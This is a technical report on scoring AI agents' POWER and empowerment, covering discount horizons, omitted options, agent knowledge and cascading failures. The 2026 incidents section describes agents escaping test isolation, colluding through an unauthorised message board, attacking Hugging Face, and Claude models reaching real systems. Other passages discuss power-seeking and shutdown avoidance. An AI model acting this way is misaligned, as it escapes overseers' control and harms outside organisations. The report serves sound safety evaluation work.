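For other agents, it helps to describe the catastrophes broadly. "More than a thousand people die" covers floods, fires and anything else with that result, so the evaluator doesn't have to think of each disaster separately. But this works only if the model's states record whether people die. The six states of the warehouse model record only where the robot is and whether it is on, so no choice of goals could give those deaths any weight.

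## Choosing the horizon: discount rates and compounding growth

An agent can get a low POWER score even when the goal distribution gives a catastrophe plenty of weight, if the catastrophe takes a long time to bring about. POWER discounts later rewards, so an agent that needs fifty steps to flood the town scores lower than one that needs two, even if both are certain to succeed.

### How delay lowers a score

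Take a goal that gives a reward of 1 for one outcome and 0 for everything else, and suppose the agent can first reach that outcome after d steps and then hold it. Its rewards have the weights γ^d, γ^(d+1) and so on, which add up to γ^d/(1−γ). Multiplying by (1−γ)/γ, as the POWER formula does, leaves

attainable value = γ^(d−1)

For the same agent with the same chance of success, an outcome fifty steps away has an attainable value of 0.006 if the discount factor γ is 0.9, 0.61 if γ is 0.99, and 0.95 if γ is 0.999 (calculated here).

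Discounting reduces an outcome's weight gradually, with no sharp cut-off at the horizon of roughly 1/(1−γ) steps. An outcome whose delay equals the horizon still counts for about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. For a delayed outcome to count for half as much, the horizon has to be about 1.4 times the delay, and for 0.9 times as much, about 9.5 times the delay.

The horizon's length in time also depends on how long each step takes. For a software agent that acts every ten seconds, a γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of a hundred steps, or about 17 minutes. A horizon of 30 days would need a γ of about 0.999996. If a modeller splits each action into ten smaller ones and leaves γ unchanged, the horizon becomes a tenth as long.

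With uniform random rewards, delay pulls the score towards 1/2, because the agent collects average rewards while it waits. Turner and colleagues prove this for an agent that has only one way forward for ℓ steps:

POWER now = (1 − γ^ℓ) × 1/2 + γ^ℓ × POWER at the end of the wait

Suppose the warehouse robot has to roll 49 steps along a corridor before it can choose among 999 bays. At the end of the corridor, its power score is 0.999. At the start, its score is 0.98 if the discount factor γ is 0.999, and 0.80 if γ is 0.99. If γ is 0.9, its score at the start is 0.503, almost the same as that of a robot that is switched off.

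Discounting weakens the one guarantee that a general score could give about unlisted catastrophes, which is that an agent can change any outcome's probability by at most 8 × (POWER − 1/2). This limit applies to outcomes that arrive at the next step. For an outcome that arrives after d steps, the evaluator has to divide the limit by γ^(d−1), where γ is the discount factor. With a POWER of 0.501 and an outcome fifty steps away, the limit is 0.013 if γ is 0.99. If γ is 0.9, the limit is 1.4, which rules out nothing because a probability can't change by more than 1.

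Delay can also reverse how a score ranks two agents. In an earlier draft, Turner and colleagues compare an agent that can choose between two permanent end states immediately with one that must wait a step before choosing among three. The agent with two end states scores 2/3 at every discount rate γ. The agent with three scores 1/2 + γ/4, which is higher only if γ is above 2/3.

Some rankings don't depend on the discount rate γ. If one state offers copies of all of another state's options, with the same delays, it ranks at least as high as the other in Turner and colleagues' vote at every value of γ. The choice of γ matters most when the larger set of options takes longer to reach.

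### When options multiply

An agent that reinvests its earnings, or copies itself onto more and more computers, may have few options for a long time and then a great many. Suppose that 1.1^d new outcomes come within its reach at step d, so that the number grows by 10% a step, and that this continues for 100 steps. The agent can then bring about any of roughly 151,600 outcomes. If each outcome is a goal with equal weight, and the model contains no others, the score is

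score = [sum of 1.1^d × γ^(d−1)] / [sum of 1.1^d], for d from 1 to 100

The score is about 0.0005 when the discount factor γ is 0.9, and 0.41 when γ is 0.99. As γ approaches 1, so does the score, because the agent can eventually bring about every outcome in the model. An agent that could reach only 70 of these outcomes, all at the next step, would also score about 0.0005.

The table compares this agent with one that grows at the same rate but stops growing after 20 steps, when it can reach 63 of the 151,600 outcomes (calculated here).

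| γ | Horizon (steps) | Stalls after 20 steps | Grows for 100 steps | Ratio of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.00013 | 0.00046 | 3.5 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.00023 | 0.013 | 57 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.00037 | 0.41 | 1,120 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.00041 | 0.91 | 2,230 |
| approaching 1 | no limit | 0.00042 | 1.00 | 2,410 |

With γ = 0.9, an agent that eventually controls everything in the model scores only three and a half times as high as one that stalls almost immediately. Both scores are so close to zero that an evaluator could easily dismiss the difference.

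If g is the growth rate, each step brings 1+g times as many new outcomes as the step before, but each of them is worth only γ times as much. The contribution to the score therefore changes by a factor of γ(1+g) from one step to the next, and the threshold is

γ(1+g) = 1

When the discount factor γ is below the threshold, each step adds less to the score than the one before, so early options dominate. Late options dominate only when γ is above the threshold, which for 10% growth per step is about 0.909, or a horizon of 11 steps. In general, if options grow at a rate of g per step, the horizon has to be longer than 1 + 1/g steps for late options to dominate. For slow growth, that is about 1.4 times the options' doubling time.

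In the example, the first fifty steps contain less than 1% of the outcomes. They contribute 62% of the score if γ is 0.9, and 1.4% if γ is 0.99. Below the threshold, even endless growth adds little to the score. If γ is 0.9, outcomes growing by 10% a step forever would add no more to it than 110 outcomes available at the next step.

The score can still be low when the discount rate is above the threshold. At 0.95, late options dominate, but the score is only 0.013 because a typical outcome is about ninety steps away.

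Real growth eventually levels off, for example when the agent has used up the available computers. After that, few or no new options appear, so the threshold no longer describes what later steps add. Most of the options arrive shortly before growth levels off, so the score is high only if the horizon is long compared with the time it takes to reach that point. If the model contained only the 63 outcomes that the stalled agent can reach, that agent would already score 0.32 at a γ of 0.9. An evaluator who knows how fast an agent's options double can't tell which horizon is long enough without also knowing when the growth will stop.

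### Counting a fixed number of steps

The evaluator measures empowerment after a chosen number of steps, n, instead of applying a discount rate. A ten-step score can't distinguish the growing agent from the one that stalls after 20 steps. Both get about 4 bits, because they don't differ until step 21. At n = 100, the growing agent gets about 17 bits and the stalling agent gets 6.

The logarithm also makes growth look slower. After the first few dozen steps, growth of 10% per step adds about 0.14 bits per step, so a plot of empowerment against n is close to a straight line even though the number of outcomes increases exponentially.

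The definition of empowerment does not specify n, and the score may not converge as n increases. The odd-even example from Turner and colleagues illustrates this problem, but a simpler case is a shuttle robot that must leave a corridor for one of two rooms at one step and return to the corridor at the next. After an odd number of steps it is in one of the two rooms, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number it is certain to be in the corridor, so its empowerment is 0. An evaluator would therefore report that the robot had no influence at n = 100 but some at n = 101. The robot's POWER does converge, approaching 7/12 as γ approaches 1, assuming uniformly distributed rewards.

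The flip happens because the robot can't stay where it is. If it always could, anything it could reach after n steps would also be within reach after n+1, so in a deterministic world the score could never fall as n increased.

Turner and colleagues also describe two worlds with equal empowerment at every n, although one gives the agent more control over its path. Suppose a robot passes through one of two rooms and then stays in one of two bays. In one warehouse each room leads to a different bay, and in the other each room leads to both. The robot can be in either of two positions after any number of steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit in both warehouses. But it can choose the room and the bay independently only in the second. With uniform rewards and a γ of 0.5, its POWER is 0.62 in the first warehouse and 0.67 in the second (calculated here).

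That extra freedom could matter for safety because it would let a robot do damage in one of the rooms and still finish in the bay where it belongs. Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring the agent's influence over whole paths, instead of single later states, might solve both problems.

### How the discount rate changes behaviour

An agent's best action can also depend on its discount rate, γ. In their earlier draft, Turner and colleagues show that in a deterministic world, some goal makes the best action change with γ if and only if the agent can face a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later.

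They also translate this into a condition on the model. Call two of the agent's possible next states P and Q. The agent must be able to step from Q to some further state that it can't step to from P. Also, either that further state is more than one step from the agent's current state, or an agent in P can neither stay there nor step to Q.

In one of their examples, the agent can take a permanent reward of x at the next step, or pass through a state worth 0 on the way to a permanent reward of 1. It should take x whenever x is greater than γ. However close γ is to 1, a more patient agent would act differently for some values of x. If x is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, these values make up 10% of cases when γ is 0.9 and 1% when γ is 0.99.

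A policy that stays optimal for every γ close enough to 1 is called Blackwell optimal. Every goal in a finite model has such a policy, but how close γ must be to 1 depends on the goal, and in a world like this no single γ below 1 is close enough for every goal. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) uses this standard to define when a discount factor is "myopic", and measures how much worse a policy does than a Blackwell optimal one. Its main analysis concerns long-horizon problems with sparse rewards. A goal that rewards only one distant catastrophe poses such a problem.

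Patience also affects the three-to-one majority of goals for which rolling on from the entrance was better than switching off. With uniform rewards, the share for which staying on is better is 1/2 + γ/4 (calculated here), which is just over half for a very impatient robot and approaches three quarters for a very patient one.

Researchers at Gladstone AI tested how the discount rate affects POWER in small grid worlds. In one experiment, a single agent with uniform random rewards moved around a maze with 31 open cells on a 7×7 grid. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) report in *Instrumental convergence* that an agent with a γ of 0.01 had the most POWER at the maze's junctions, where it had the most next moves available. With a long horizon, POWER was concentrated in fewer cells, near the centre of the maze. Two of the junctions offered equally many moves, but one was at least ten steps from the furthest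 cell, while the other was within seven steps of every cell. Their scores were about equal at a γ of 0.01, but the more central junction scored higher at 0.99.

Harris and simonsdsuo then put two agents in the maze, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI, and didn't let them occupy the same cell. At a γ of 0.99, the AI agent had the most POWER where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. When they tried different discount rates, this advantage appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above 0.9. Below that, being able to block the corridor made no visible difference to the AI agent's POWER, so an evaluator who computed the score only at 0.9 or lower could have missed the trap.

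A more negative correlation between the two agents' POWER across all positions means more conflict. Banning shared cells reduced conflict between short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1), moving the correlation from −0.54 to −0.45, but increased it between far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99), moving the correlation from −0.32 to −0.45.

Harris and simonsdsuo call their evidence anecdotal and don't include the data for the abrupt change. A few small mazes can't establish how common such changes are, but they do show that a low score at one discount rate may not stay low at a slightly higher one.

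### Three different horizons

In the Gladstone experiments, γ determined both how the score weighted later rewards and how patient the simulated agents were. With a real system, an evaluator needs to keep three things apart:

- the measure's discount rate, which the evaluator chooses and which determines how much later outcomes count in the score
- the agent's own discount rate, which describes how much it cares about later outcomes
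- the agent's planning range, which is how many steps ahead it can work out what to do

Suppose an agent can either enter a bay that it values at 0.6 or work for fifty steps towards an outcome that it values at 1. If the agent's own γ is 0.99, the distant outcome is worth 0.61 to it now, so it will start working. If its γ is 0.9, it will enter the bay. The evaluator's score is the same in both cases because exact POWER depends on the measure's discount rate, not the agent's. The risk arises when the measure discounts the future more steeply than the agent does.

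An evaluator might set the measure's γ equal to the agent's to exclude outcomes too distant for the agent to care about. The score would then depend on a claim about the agent's inclinations, which someone would have to establish separately. The discount rate that developers use in training doesn't establish it, since a trained system may not discount the future at that rate. An agent that cares only about the next ten steps can also cause harm fifty steps later, just as a person who wants a quick profit can leave behind a polluted river.

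A short planning range is a different kind of limitation, which exact POWER ignores because it assumes perfect play. A ten-step planning range doesn't justify a ten-step horizon in the score, because an agent may complete a fifty-step plan without planning it all at once. If at every stage it picks the option that brings in the most money or access within ten steps, it may end up with far more of both than it could have planned for at the start. People can also give it a longer plan to follow.

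### The case for a short horizon

The best argument for a short horizon is that models become less reliable the further ahead they predict. If each predicted step has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a fifty-step prediction has a 61% chance of being entirely right, and a five-hundred-step prediction has less than a 1% chance. A score computed with γ = 0.9999 may depend mostly on parts of the model that nobody has been able to check.

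Uncertainty about the distant future is a good reason to distrust a long-horizon score, but it doesn't make a short-horizon score reassuring. An investor who discounts distant gains they can't predict is being cautious. Using the same discount in a safety test means treating uncertainty about what an agent could do later as evidence that it could do little.

Another argument for a short horizon is that many deployments are short. A γ of 0.95 is mathematically equivalent to a 5% chance at each step that everything stops, ending all further rewards. If an agent and all its effects will disappear after about twenty steps, a horizon of that length is reasonable.

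In real deployments, an agent's work may continue beyond a single session. An agent that saves notes can resume its work in the next session, so five sessions of ten steps are enough for a fifty-step plan. Copies can also shorten the plan. If the work divides evenly and its parts can be done in any order, ten copies can finish fifty steps' worth in five steps. The agent's effects may also continue after it stops. If it opens a valve at its first step and then stops, and the town floods fifty steps later, the flood has an attainable value of only 0.006 at a γ of 0.9. The horizon has to cover the time until the harm occurs, even if the agent is off for most of it.

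A series of short tasks can also reward long-term preparation. Turner and colleagues motivate POWER partly by imagining an agent that receives a new task from time to time and can move to any state in the downtime between tasks. To do as well as possible over time, it should use the downtime to move to the state with the highest average value across the tasks it might receive. An agent that keeps its position from one task to the next therefore has a reason to strengthen that position, even if each task is short.

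Using a short horizon to represent a planned shutdown also assumes that the agent can't prevent the shutdown. It is safer to include "off" as a state in the world model, along with whatever is supposed to switch the agent off. The calculation can then show whether any policy avoids shutdown.

### Reporting a curve

Since no single discount rate suits every goal, an evaluator should report the score at several rates. Horizons of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps, which correspond to γ values of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999, are a reasonable start if the evaluator also converts them into hours or days. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so the curve has no jumps, but it can climb steeply, and the evaluator should test more rates where it does.

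If a curve is still rising at its longest horizon, the agent has options that the shorter horizons left out. A flat curve can still miss more distant options. An outcome 10,000 steps away has an attainable value of 0.00005 at a γ of 0.999 and 0.37 at 0.9999, so a curve that ends at 0.999 would barely show it.

Reporting only the longest horizon would be a mistake, because a γ close to 1 gives little weight to anything temporary. If the agent can cause a flood at the next step and the flood lasts ten steps, the attainable value is 1 − γ^10, which is 0.65 at a γ of 0.9 but only 0.01 at 0.999. If the flood is fifty steps away and lasts ten, the attainable value stays below 0.07 at every discount rate, even if the agent is certain to succeed. Rewarding the state "the town has flooded", which remains true after the water has gone, avoids the problem.

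For a catastrophe on the evaluator's list, a simpler curve plots, for each step T, the highest probability with which any policy could cause the catastrophe by then. This curve needs no discount rate. For any one of the growing agent's late outcomes, the curve stays at 0 until the outcome comes within reach and is 1 from then on. The plot shows when the danger begins, and the evaluator can compare that time with how long the agent, its copies and its effects will last.

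## Modelling the options: what the evaluator leaves out and what the agent knows

An evaluator can choose the right goals and a long enough horizon and still get a misleading score, because the calculation counts only the options in the world model. The score overstates what the agent can do if the agent knows less about its surroundings than whoever wrote the model, and it may leave out the options that matter most if the agent knows more.

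### When the agent knows less

Exact POWER credits an agent with every plan that would work, including plans it could never find, which is why anyone who can buy a lottery ticket counts as able to win. Turner and colleagues propose a variant for agents with limited knowledge, which they call suboptimal POWER. For each goal, it replaces the best possible policy with, informally, the best policy that the agent knows about:

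suboptimal POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ) × the average, over goals R, of V(next state, R)

Here V is the total discounted reward that the agent would collect from the next state onwards by following the policy it knows. If that policy is optimal for every goal, the result equals ordinary POWER.

Their example is the world with five permanent end states, two of which are almost impossible to find by trial and error. The number of actions is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. At the start, half the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half lead to end state 1 and half to end state 2. On the right, one action leads to end state 3, another leads to end state 4, and all the others lead to end state 5.

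The table shows how the agent's score rises as it learns, assuming uniform rewards and a very long horizon. The scores at the two forks were calculated for this report.

| What the agent knows | At the start | At the left fork | At the right fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| How to reach end states 1, 2 and 5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| How to reach all five | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

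Which fork offers more power depends on which end states the agent knows about. An agent that knows about three of the five has more choice on the left, but one that knows about all five has more on the right.

An evaluator who reports 0.83 for an agent that knows only three end states overstates its ability, but in a safety test overstating is better than understating. Correcting the score to 0.75 is risky because that figure depends on what the agent knows today. If the agent learns the two missing actions tomorrow, its score rises to 0.83 even though its body, surroundings and available actions have not changed.

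Even an agent that knows little may seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* considers many kinds of decision-maker, including random ones and ones that learn from their environment. It finds that many are "retargetable", which roughly means that someone can redirect them towards different outcomes, and that this is enough to make them tend to seek power.

### Opening a safe and knowing the combination

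AI researchers discussed the difference between ability and knowledge long before anyone defined POWER. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes used the example of a combination safe. Anyone can physically open it by turning the dial to the right numbers, but most people can't open it in the everyday sense because they don't know the numbers. Robert Moore later developed a formal theory of how knowledge and action depend on each other, in which an agent needs to know which action will achieve its goal.

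Logics of knowing how express the difference through the order of two claims:

- For every combination the safe might have, there is a plan that opens it.
- There is a plan that opens the safe, whichever combination it has.

Anyone who can turn the dial has the ability in the first sense, which is the sense exact POWER uses. The second sense requires having a plan that works in every case the person can't rule out.

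An agent that doesn't know the combination may still have such a plan, because it can try every combination in turn. If the combination has six digits and each try takes a second, the agent will open the safe within 11.6 days, unless somebody stops it. A short horizon can make such an agent look unable to open the safe. With a γ of 0.99 per try, the attainable value of opening the safe is 1 for an agent that knows the combination and about 0.0001 for one that has to search (calculated here).

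Someone could also tell the agent the combination, which is only six digits long. Even in Turner and colleagues' example, where trial and error is hopeless, a file of about 4.2 gigabytes could specify one of the two rare actions. An evaluator who counts an agent's ignorance as a limit on its power therefore needs a reason to think the ignorance will last. There is little reason to think so if the agent can search the web, read a manual or talk to other agents.

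### When the agent knows more

Suppose the agent knows how to reach all five end states, but the evaluator's model contains only 1, 2 and 5. The evaluator reports a score of 0.75 at the start when the true score is 0.83, an error that many people would tolerate. But if end state 3 is a flooded town, the evaluator's model gives the flood an attainable value of 0 when the true value is 1, which is the largest error possible in an attainable value.

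The error in the general score is bigger at the right fork. The evaluator's model includes only one path from there, so the agent scores 0.50, the same as a switched-off robot. The agent can actually choose among three permanent futures.

In larger models, omissions are much harder to see in a general score. If the model contains k of the end states within the agent's reach and omits m others, POWER with uniform rewards is too low by

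m / ((k+1)(k+m+1))

If a model includes 999 end states and omits one, the error in its score is about 0.000001. Two teams could model the same agent independently and agree on its score to five decimal places, even if one included the flood and the other never thought of it. Their agreement would be almost no evidence that either model was complete.

A worst-case score would show the disagreement at once, because one team would report 1 for the flood and the other 0. This makes it more useful for comparing two models. But if both teams overlook the same route, both will report 0, and the omission won't be visible from the scores.

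### How merging hides options

An evaluator has to leave things out, because nobody can list a capable agent's actions one by one. An AI system that writes messages of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), choosing each from a vocabulary of 100,000, can write 10^5000 different messages. The evaluator has to treat huge numbers of them as the same action, such as "send a message to the supplier".

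Merging equivalent actions leaves the score unchanged. Turner and colleagues call two actions equivalent in a given state if every possible next state has the same probability under both. But to confirm that two actions are equivalent, a modeller has to know what both of them do. Two messages to a supplier may look alike but have very different effects on the supplier's computer.

When a modeller merges actions that aren't equivalent, an outcome the agent can choose may appear in the model as chance. Suppose the warehouse robot faces a panel of a hundred buttons, of which ninety-nine send it permanently to bay A and one sends it permanently to bay C. A modeller who has watched the robot press buttons at random replaces all hundred with one action, "press a button", which leads to bay C 1% of the time. The robot in this model has no choices, so it has a POWER of 0.5, an empowerment of 0 bits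 and a 1% chance of reaching bay C. The real robot can learn which button is which, so it has a POWER of 0.67 and an empowerment of 1 bit, and it can reach bay C every time it tries.

Merging different situations into one state causes similar errors. Suppose the door to bay C opens only for a robot carrying a badge from the office. The model has a single state for the junction, whether or not the robot has the badge. The robot had it on one in fifty past visits, so the modeller gives the door a 2% chance of opening. But a robot that fetches the badge first gets through every time. The model can't represent this because its probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and the state doesn't record whether the robot has the badge.

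The model can also become outdated after the test. Exact POWER allows for an agent getting better at using the actions in its model, but not for actions that become available later, for example through a new software tool or an account on another company's system. If someone gives the robot a badge after the test, its old score no longer describes it, even if that score was calculated perfectly.

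### What turned out to be reachable in 2026

Two sets of tests in 2026 show how wrong experts can be about what an agent is able to reach. In July, OpenAI was evaluating several models on cybersecurity tasks. As OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains, the company had put controls in place to isolate the models from the internet, and in most of its training and testing it also meant the agents to be isolated from one another. In fact, the agents were able to reach:

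- each other
- the internet
- OpenAI's internal research infrastructure
- the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets

The assumption of isolation had been false for weeks. According to OpenAI, agents in training runs began leaving messages for each other on 12 May, and one first gained unintended internet access on 26 May. An internal team observed both in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know about the messages or realise what they meant. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the agents on 19 July, 54 days after the first unintended internet access. For most of that time, an evaluator who relied on the official description of the tests would have been using a world model that some people at the company had evidence against.

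Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents in separate test environments communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. A world model with one agent in one closed environment would have left out more than a thousand possible collaborators. The investigators didn't assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the public has mainly the company's own account of that.

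After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been working on "capture-the-flag" exercises, a standard kind of hacking challenge. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the instructions described a simulated environment with no internet access. The models did have internet access, however, and *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

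OpenAI's agents got past barriers that existed. In Anthropic's case, the barrier that everyone was counting on wasn't there.

The three incidents took place in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one run in 23,500. If runs are independent and that rate is typical, someone who watched 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of seeing at least one in which a model got into a real system (calculated here). A long series of uneventful tests can therefore be weak evidence that an agent is isolated.

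These tests asked models to break into computer systems, and OpenAI was running its models with reduced safeguards, so the rate may be very different for an agent that handles invoices. But people who test hacking ability also have a particular reason to get isolation right. Although the incidents concern the setup of the tests rather than power scores, anyone who had computed a score from the intended setup would have made the same mistakes.

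OpenAI's agents were wrong about their surroundings too. Many thought the automatic grader would check how they had obtained their answers, so they were still attacking Hugging Face days after finding a correct answer. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't make that check, and the company concludes that the agents' efforts did not improve their results. An observer with a perfect model of the test would have seen no reason for the attack. To predict it, the observer would have needed to know what the agents believed.

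### Inferring what an agent believes

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove limits on what an evaluator can learn about an agent's beliefs by watching what it does. They assume that the agent has an internal model of the world and chooses whatever that model predicts will work best. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions in the environment where the evaluator has observed it. The evaluator sees those effects too, but not the agent's internal model.

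In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients have one of two blood pressure levels, and the AI has learned exactly how well each treatment works. Doctors then consider using the AI for patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at the level that 40% of the original patients had. The table shows what two internal models predict.

| | Treatment A succeeds | Treatment B succeeds |
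|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit everything the observer has seen, but an AI with the first model would choose treatment B for the new patients and an AI with the second would choose treatment A. The observer can't tell which model is right, because 60% of the original patients had the other level of blood pressure, and nobody has seen how those people respond to either treatment once the drug has changed their blood pressure.

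Bellot and colleagues work out exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. In a simple case like this one, the observer has to assume that one treatment fails for everyone whose response is unknown and that the other succeeds for all of them. If the first treatment still does better, the AI will not choose the second. Otherwise, some internal model that fits the observations would lead the AI to choose the second.

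Among the original patients who already had the relevant blood pressure, treatment B always succeeded and treatment A succeeded half the time. Even with this large difference, the observer could rule out treatment A only if these patients made up more than two thirds of the total (calculated here), but they made up 40%.

Observing the agent in more environments narrows the range of models it might have, and so does knowing something about which factors influence which. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent is told only that part of its environment has changed, and not how, no amount of earlier behaviour can rule out any decision.

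These theorems are about what an agent will choose, which exact POWER isn't meant to predict. They matter when an evaluator wants to report a lower score on the grounds that the agent doesn't know about an option or wouldn't see the point of it. Suboptimal POWER depends on claims of this kind for every goal in the distribution. The medical example suggests how hard such claims are to support from behaviour alone, even when the observer has complete data on both treatments, knows the AI's goal, and can assume that the AI reasons perfectly.

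The theorems also apply only to agents that have a world model. Bellot and colleagues cite earlier results showing that agents able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in their environment must have learned one, but a simpler agent might not have one.

### Would a more generous model solve the problem?

An evaluator who isn't sure whether the agent has some option could include it in the model. Extra options never lower an exact POWER score, so if the model contains everything the agent can do, along with some things it can't, the agent's true score is no higher than the calculated one. A low score on such a model would be good evidence.

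This works well for merged states and actions. For the panel of a hundred buttons, the evaluator can let the robot choose which bay it ends up in, without knowing which button leads where. For the door to bay C, the evaluator can assume that the robot always has the badge. Both changes remove the error and take little effort.

Assuming that an agent has every option it might have makes a low power score hard to reach when the evaluator doubts the agent's isolation. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that the isolation will fail and, to be careful, assumes that the agent could then do anything. In the evaluator's model, the agent then has at least a 1% chance of causing any catastrophe on the evaluator's list, whatever other restrictions the model includes. To get that figure below one in a million, the evaluator would have to be more than 99.9999% sure of the isolation. In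 the runs that Anthropic reviewed, models got into real systems at a rate of about 43 per million.

The same doubt would barely change a general score. If the agent is otherwise inert and the model has thousands of outcomes, the 1% chance that it could bring about any outcome it chose raises its POWER only from 0.5 to about 0.505.

The medical AI shows how quickly caution can use up the information in a prediction. Under the original assumptions, the AI might believe that treatment B's success rate for the new patients is anywhere from 40 percentage points below treatment A's to 80 points above. Bellot and colleagues then relax the assumptions one at a time:

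| What the observer assumes | Treatment B's possible advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs about the original patients are exactly right | −40 to +80 |
| Those beliefs may be slightly wrong | −55 to +88 |
| The AI pursues its own idea of success, which matches at least 90% of recorded successes | −64 to +82 |
| The AI pursues its own idea of success, which may have nothing to do with the record | −100 to +100 |

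The last range covers every possible answer. Similarly, a world model that allows for everything the evaluator can't exclude may produce a score so high that it gives no information about the particular agent.

A generous model also leaves out any option that everyone is sure the agent lacks. Anthropic's instructions told the AI models that they had no internet access. Someone who firmly believed that would have had no reason to add the internet to a model of the AIs' options "just in case".

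It helps to ask about an agent's boundaries instead of its options. Nobody can list everything an agent could do on the internet, but an engineer can check, before and after every test, whether its computer has a connection. If it does, the evaluator treats everything on the internet as within the agent's reach, and otherwise leaves the internet out of the model.

The drawback of this method is that it gives a high score to any agent with an outside connection, including most agents that people would want to use. It can clear only an agent that has very little contact with the outside world. That contact includes the people who read what the agent writes, so the model should include them too.

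## Checking for few options with large effects: trigger actions and fragile infrastructure

An agent with very little outside contact can get a low power score even on a complete world model. To conclude that the agent is safe, the evaluator also has to assume that few options mean small effects. That assumption fails if one of the options is a trigger action, a single action that starts a large process that continues without the agent.

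### Fine control and large effects

The table compares four agents that each make one permanent choice (calculated here, with uniform rewards).

| What the agent controls | End states in reach | POWER | Empowerment (bits) | Homes it could black out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lamp | 2 | 0.667 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten lamps, each separately | 1,024 | 0.999 | 10 | 0 |
| One switch for a million homes | 2 | 0.667 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
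| A million homes, each separately | 2^1,000,000 | almost 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The agent with one switch for a million homes can cause as complete a blackout as the agent that controls each home separately, but it scores the same as the agent with one lamp. Both measures rise when an agent can control outcomes more finely. An agent needs a great many options to decide exactly which homes keep their power, but only one to cut them all off. Making an outcome larger changes neither score, as in the earlier example where a flood replaced the boxes.

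POWER is even lower if nobody can predict where the process will end. An agent that can either leave things as they are or start a process that ends at random in one of many thousands of permanent states scores about 0.625, the same as the agent that could guarantee a flood or leave the result to chance. It has less control over the result, but the damage may be just as great.

The option to run a small risk of disaster barely raises an agent's POWER or empowerment. An agent whose only choice is whether to run a 1% risk of a national blackout has a POWER of 0.5017 and an empowerment of about 0.005 bits (calculated for this report). An evaluator could easily mistake these scores for those of an inert agent.

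Effective empowerment has the same limitation. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) defines it by comparing how likely a later state is after a particular action with how likely it is after the agent's usual mix of actions. The formula doesn't measure how much the later state differs from the present one. If an agent used a trigger action in one decision out of a thousand, the choice to use it or not would carry about 0.011 bits (calculated here), whether the action switched off a lamp or a country's power grid.

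### How one failure becomes a hundred

Suppose each failure in a system causes m further failures on average. One initial failure then causes m failures in the next round, m² in the round after that, and so on. If m is below 1, the average total is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1−m)

The total is 10 when m is 0.9 and 100 when m is 0.99. When m is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and a single failure can spread through the whole system. The agent has the same two options in every case, which are to start the first failure or not.

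Most cascades are much smaller than the average. The figures in the table are calculated here, assuming that the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent rare events.

| m | Average total failures | Cascades that stop after one or two failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 79% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 56% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 51% |
| 1.1 | no limit | 45% |

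An evaluator who tried the trigger action once would probably see little happen and would learn almost nothing about whether the average was 10 or 100. Even when m is 1.1, about 82% of cascades die out without spreading through the system.

### Thresholds in connected networks

The formula treats m as fixed, but in some systems each failure makes the next one more likely. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. A node works only if it is connected to the main body of its own network and its partner in the other network works. A failure in one network can therefore cause failures in the other, which can cause more in the first.

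A single random network has a main body as long as its nodes have more than one link each on average, while two interdependent random networks need about 2.45 links per node. In a single network with an average of four links per node, the main body shrinks smoothly as random nodes fail, and disappears when 75% have failed. In an interdependent pair with the same number of links, the main body collapses suddenly when about 39% have failed. About 31% of the nodes still work just before that point, and almost none do just after it. The 39% and 31% figures follow from Buldyrev and colleagues' formulas.

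Single networks with a few very well-connected nodes tolerate random failures well. But Buldyrev and colleagues found that having such nodes makes interdependent networks more vulnerable to random failures, because a well-connected node in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

*Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (Dilmoney, Gross and colleagues, 2025) later linked these collapses to m. It shows that at the threshold, each failure causes one more on average. Failures can continue at a roughly steady rate for many rounds, and the cascade may still die out. If it doesn't, the accumulated failures weaken the network until m rises above 1 and the network collapses abruptly. In an epidemic, by contrast, m falls because each infection leaves fewer people to infect.

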